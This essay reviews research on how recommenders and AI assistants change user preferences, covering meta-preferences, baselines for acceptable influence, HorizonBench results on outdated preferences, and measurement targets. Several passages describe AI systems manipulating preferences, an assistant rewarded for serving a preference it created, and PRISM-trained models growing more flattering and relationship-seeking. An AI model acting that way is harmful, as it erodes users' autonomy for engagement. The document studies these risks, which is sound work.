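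Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that even a perfect baseline would only show which changes in people's preferences the recommender caused, and people welcome some of those changes. To separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, a developer has to know people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences.

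People have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a kind of film but wishes they didn't. A meta-preference can also concern the future. Someone who dislikes mushrooms may want to start enjoying them, and a recommender that penalised every shift in preferences would never help them do so. People also care how they change, and may be happy to acquire a taste through cooking lessons but not through hidden advertising. These distinctions build on *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which argues that aligning AI with human preferences is futile unless developers acknowledge that AI can change them.

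One reply is to choose a better baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it should depend on the setting, so that an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor. They would then limit the difference between how people's preferences develop with the AI and how they develop under the baseline:

sum of differences over time ≤ B, and difference at any one time ≤ δ

A pupil could then change a lot, as long as a human tutor would have changed them about as much. Kanwal and Tran don't set values for B or δ, and the formula doesn't determine them.

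Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their model expresses meta-preferences only indirectly. They suggest letting reward functions score the change from one θ to another. In the news example, suppose the user initially counts becoming a clickbait fan as a loss of 3 points. By current preferences, clickbait twice then scores 13 − 3 = 10, which is less than the 12 for news. Any loss above 1 point would put news ahead. For a user who wanted to change, the score for the change would be positive.

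Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. To do this, a recommender would have to predict the change, and the estimates in the simulation suggest that even its direction can be hard to predict.

### Finding out what people want to want

Clicks are weak evidence of meta-preferences. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) considers a user who skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds. The recommender records the same twelve seconds whether the user enjoyed the video, watched only because it was eye-catching and thinks such videos are a waste of time, hated it, or stopped scrolling because a spouse was talking.

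Choices that people make in advance are more informative. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let people set phone use limits they could not easily override. Nobody paid them to, but 78 percent set binding limits and kept them until the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that many people wanted to use their phones less than they did. But a time limit covers only the amount of use, and people cannot set a similar limit on how much an assistant changes their politics.

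Developers can also ask people what they want. The returning PRISM participants surveyed by Kirk and colleagues preferred AI systems that do this to systems that infer preferences from chat histories or demographics. People are also fairly good at predicting some of their own reactions. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of the film site MovieLens, a person's single guess about a film predicted their later rating better than all the site's automatic signals combined. However, most people ignored the request to guess, and those who felt surest were somewhat too optimistic. Predicting whether you will enjoy a film is also much easier than judging whether you would want to become a person with different values.

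Meta-preferences may drift too. Ashton and Franklin consider them more stable than ordinary preferences but concede that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then satisfy them. The clickbait reader might come to think that following the news is for anxious people. Kanwal and Tran's test of *reflective endorsement* has the same weakness, because people judge what happened by the preferences they end up with. A thorough conversion would pass, so Kanwal and Tran must rely heavily on their separate limit on the amount of influence to rule it out.

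Researchers could record people's views of a possible change before it happens and ask again afterwards. The answers would leave four kinds of case:

| | Approves afterwards | Disapproves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved beforehand** | Someone who wanted to enjoy exercise and now does | The unhappy poet |
| **Disapproved beforehand** | Bob the believer, but also a bigot who has learned better | Someone who has picked up a habit they never wanted |

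Meta-preferences settle the top-left and bottom-right cases fairly well, but they don't help in the bottom-left case, where people would give the same answers after indoctrination as after moral growth.

### The case for letting people change

An AI that served only people's initial preferences would treat any change in them through learning as harm. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' mistaken beliefs about how learning works influenced what they wanted from their education, and that correcting those beliefs changed what they wanted. An AI that kept serving the students' initial preferences would preserve the effect of those mistakes. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose that an AI must at least not add to factual errors that affect people's preferences, and may reduce those errors where the evidence is reliable.

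AI can also help people learn about themselves. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists on related themes, which led her to question her sexuality. But users often don't know why they see what they see. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman in London whose feed fills with conservative religious content. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives, but the recommender has only used her location. Brown wants recommenders to explain their choices so that people don't change how they see themselves because of a misunderstanding.

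Other researchers have tried to define which changes are acceptable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, gives criteria for identifying when an AI distorts a user's values. The criteria exclude conversations in which the AI helped someone express values they already held or corrected a factual misunderstanding on which a moral view depended. These criteria are sensible but hard to apply to a transcript alone, because it may not show what the user believed beforehand. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) takes Socratic philosophy as the model for changing people's views without reducing their autonomy, and contrasts it with rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose.

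Moral views can also shift quickly without any AI. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people took part in three to five sessions each, choosing which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly. Participants changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to answer more randomly.

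Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. The two are hard to tell apart in their data, because someone who considers fewer facts in the last session may have worked out what matters or may have grown bored. An AI that serves the last answers may therefore be copying the effects of boredom, but if it keeps to the first answers it may miss moral progress.

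An AI with more power to change what people want needs stronger evidence that the change is good for them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) states this as a general principle. It calls for people to endorse the change on reflection, for the change to be reversible, and for measures of well-being that don't depend on what people click or buy. Reversibility is especially useful when nobody can yet tell growth from manipulation, because it lets people correct a mistake later.

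### Old preferences and saved defaults in agents

Some assistants keep following old preferences because they don't detect that the user has changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice, but never says so. The study tested 25 models on 4,245 questions about simulated users with six months of conversations. Each question had five possible answers, and when a preference had changed, one of them usually fitted the old preference. All 25 models chose this outdated answer more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 percent of the questions right. For two of the newest models tested, adding a sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points.

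To make the simulated users realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 real people seven times over 13 weeks. After 17.5 percent of planned events, such as a new experience, two to five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those ratings would probably have moved without the event, and a comparison with people whose plans fell through could show how many. Even if the events caused all of these shifts, an assistant that assumed every such event had changed its user would be wrong more than four times out of five, so it would often be safer for the assistant to ask.

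Developers are also building memory systems that track changes in users' preferences. In one case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a system that kept an updated summary crossed out a user's old tastes for spicy food and pork, while one that retrieved similar passages from past records could not demote outdated ones. *HabitusMem* (2026) keeps a withdrawn preference but marks it as no longer valid, so that an agent can recognise and avoid it even when it is worded differently. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether agents can track preferences that differ between work and private life and change over time.

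These systems aim to serve current preferences. In one *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) test, an assistant's answer counts as correct only if it follows the user's newer preference. That is reasonable when someone has stopped eating pork. But if the assistant talked the user into the new preference, the same scoring would reward it for serving a preference it had created. If the assistant's memory also recorded what led to each change, such as a life event or the assistant's suggestion, developers could treat those cases differently.

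An agent that acts for its user can also turn a single decision into a habit. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, imagine a traveller who tells a booking agent that New York's JFK airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent saves this preference and applies it to later trips, even when a short journey to the airport matters more. In another example, a traveller pays once with a personal card because the company account is unavailable. The agent keeps suggesting that card, the traveller keeps accepting for convenience, and soon the traveller is routinely lending money to their employer.

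Each time a user accepts an agent's suggestion, it looks like new evidence of a preference, but it may only show that accepting is easy. Long and Chilton propose letting users edit saved preferences and having agents ask from time to time whether to keep them. Their paper is an argument with invented examples, but it would be simple to test whether people accept whatever the agent suggests. A booking service could randomly vary which airport its agent suggests first for comparable trips. If 90 percent of travellers accept JFK when the agent suggests it first, and 85 percent accept LaGuardia when the agent suggests that first, most of them are accepting whichever airport they are offered.

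### What each target requires researchers to measure

| Target | Measurement needed | Data so far |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Answers from before the AI had any influence, repeated to estimate noise | PRISM has answers from 2023, but about four fifths of those who returned had already used a language model |
| Current preferences | Direct questions repeated during use | Plenty of clicks and ratings, with the defects described earlier; few repeated surveys |
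| Final preferences | Judgments of the same AI behaviour after long use | Mostly second ratings after hours or days |
| Counterfactual preferences | Answers from similar people randomly assigned not to use the AI | Field experiments on a few attitudes over weeks or months |
| Considered preferences | Judgments after people have had good information, real options and time to think | No agreed test of when these conditions are met |
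| All reachable preferences (ParetoUD) | How every change the AI could cause would alter a person's judgments | Simulations only |
| Meta-preferences | Views of a possible change, collected before and after it | Indirect evidence, such as screen-time limits |

People's preference ratings can remain useful for years. Kirk and colleagues trained models on the PRISM ratings from 2023 and had the same people judge them two years later. Participants preferred these models to a generic one, although training on a person's own ratings was only slightly better than training on everybody's. The training also made the models more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, but the traits may harm them over time, so even a stable preference can be a poor training target.

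Counterfactual preferences are the hardest to measure for any particular person, because a control group gives only an average. If its members end up valuing news at 5 on average, one user's counterfactual value might still be 2 or 8. A personalised AI that served counterfactual preferences would need a separate prediction for each user. No experiment can check such a prediction directly, because nobody can both use the AI and not use it over the same two years.
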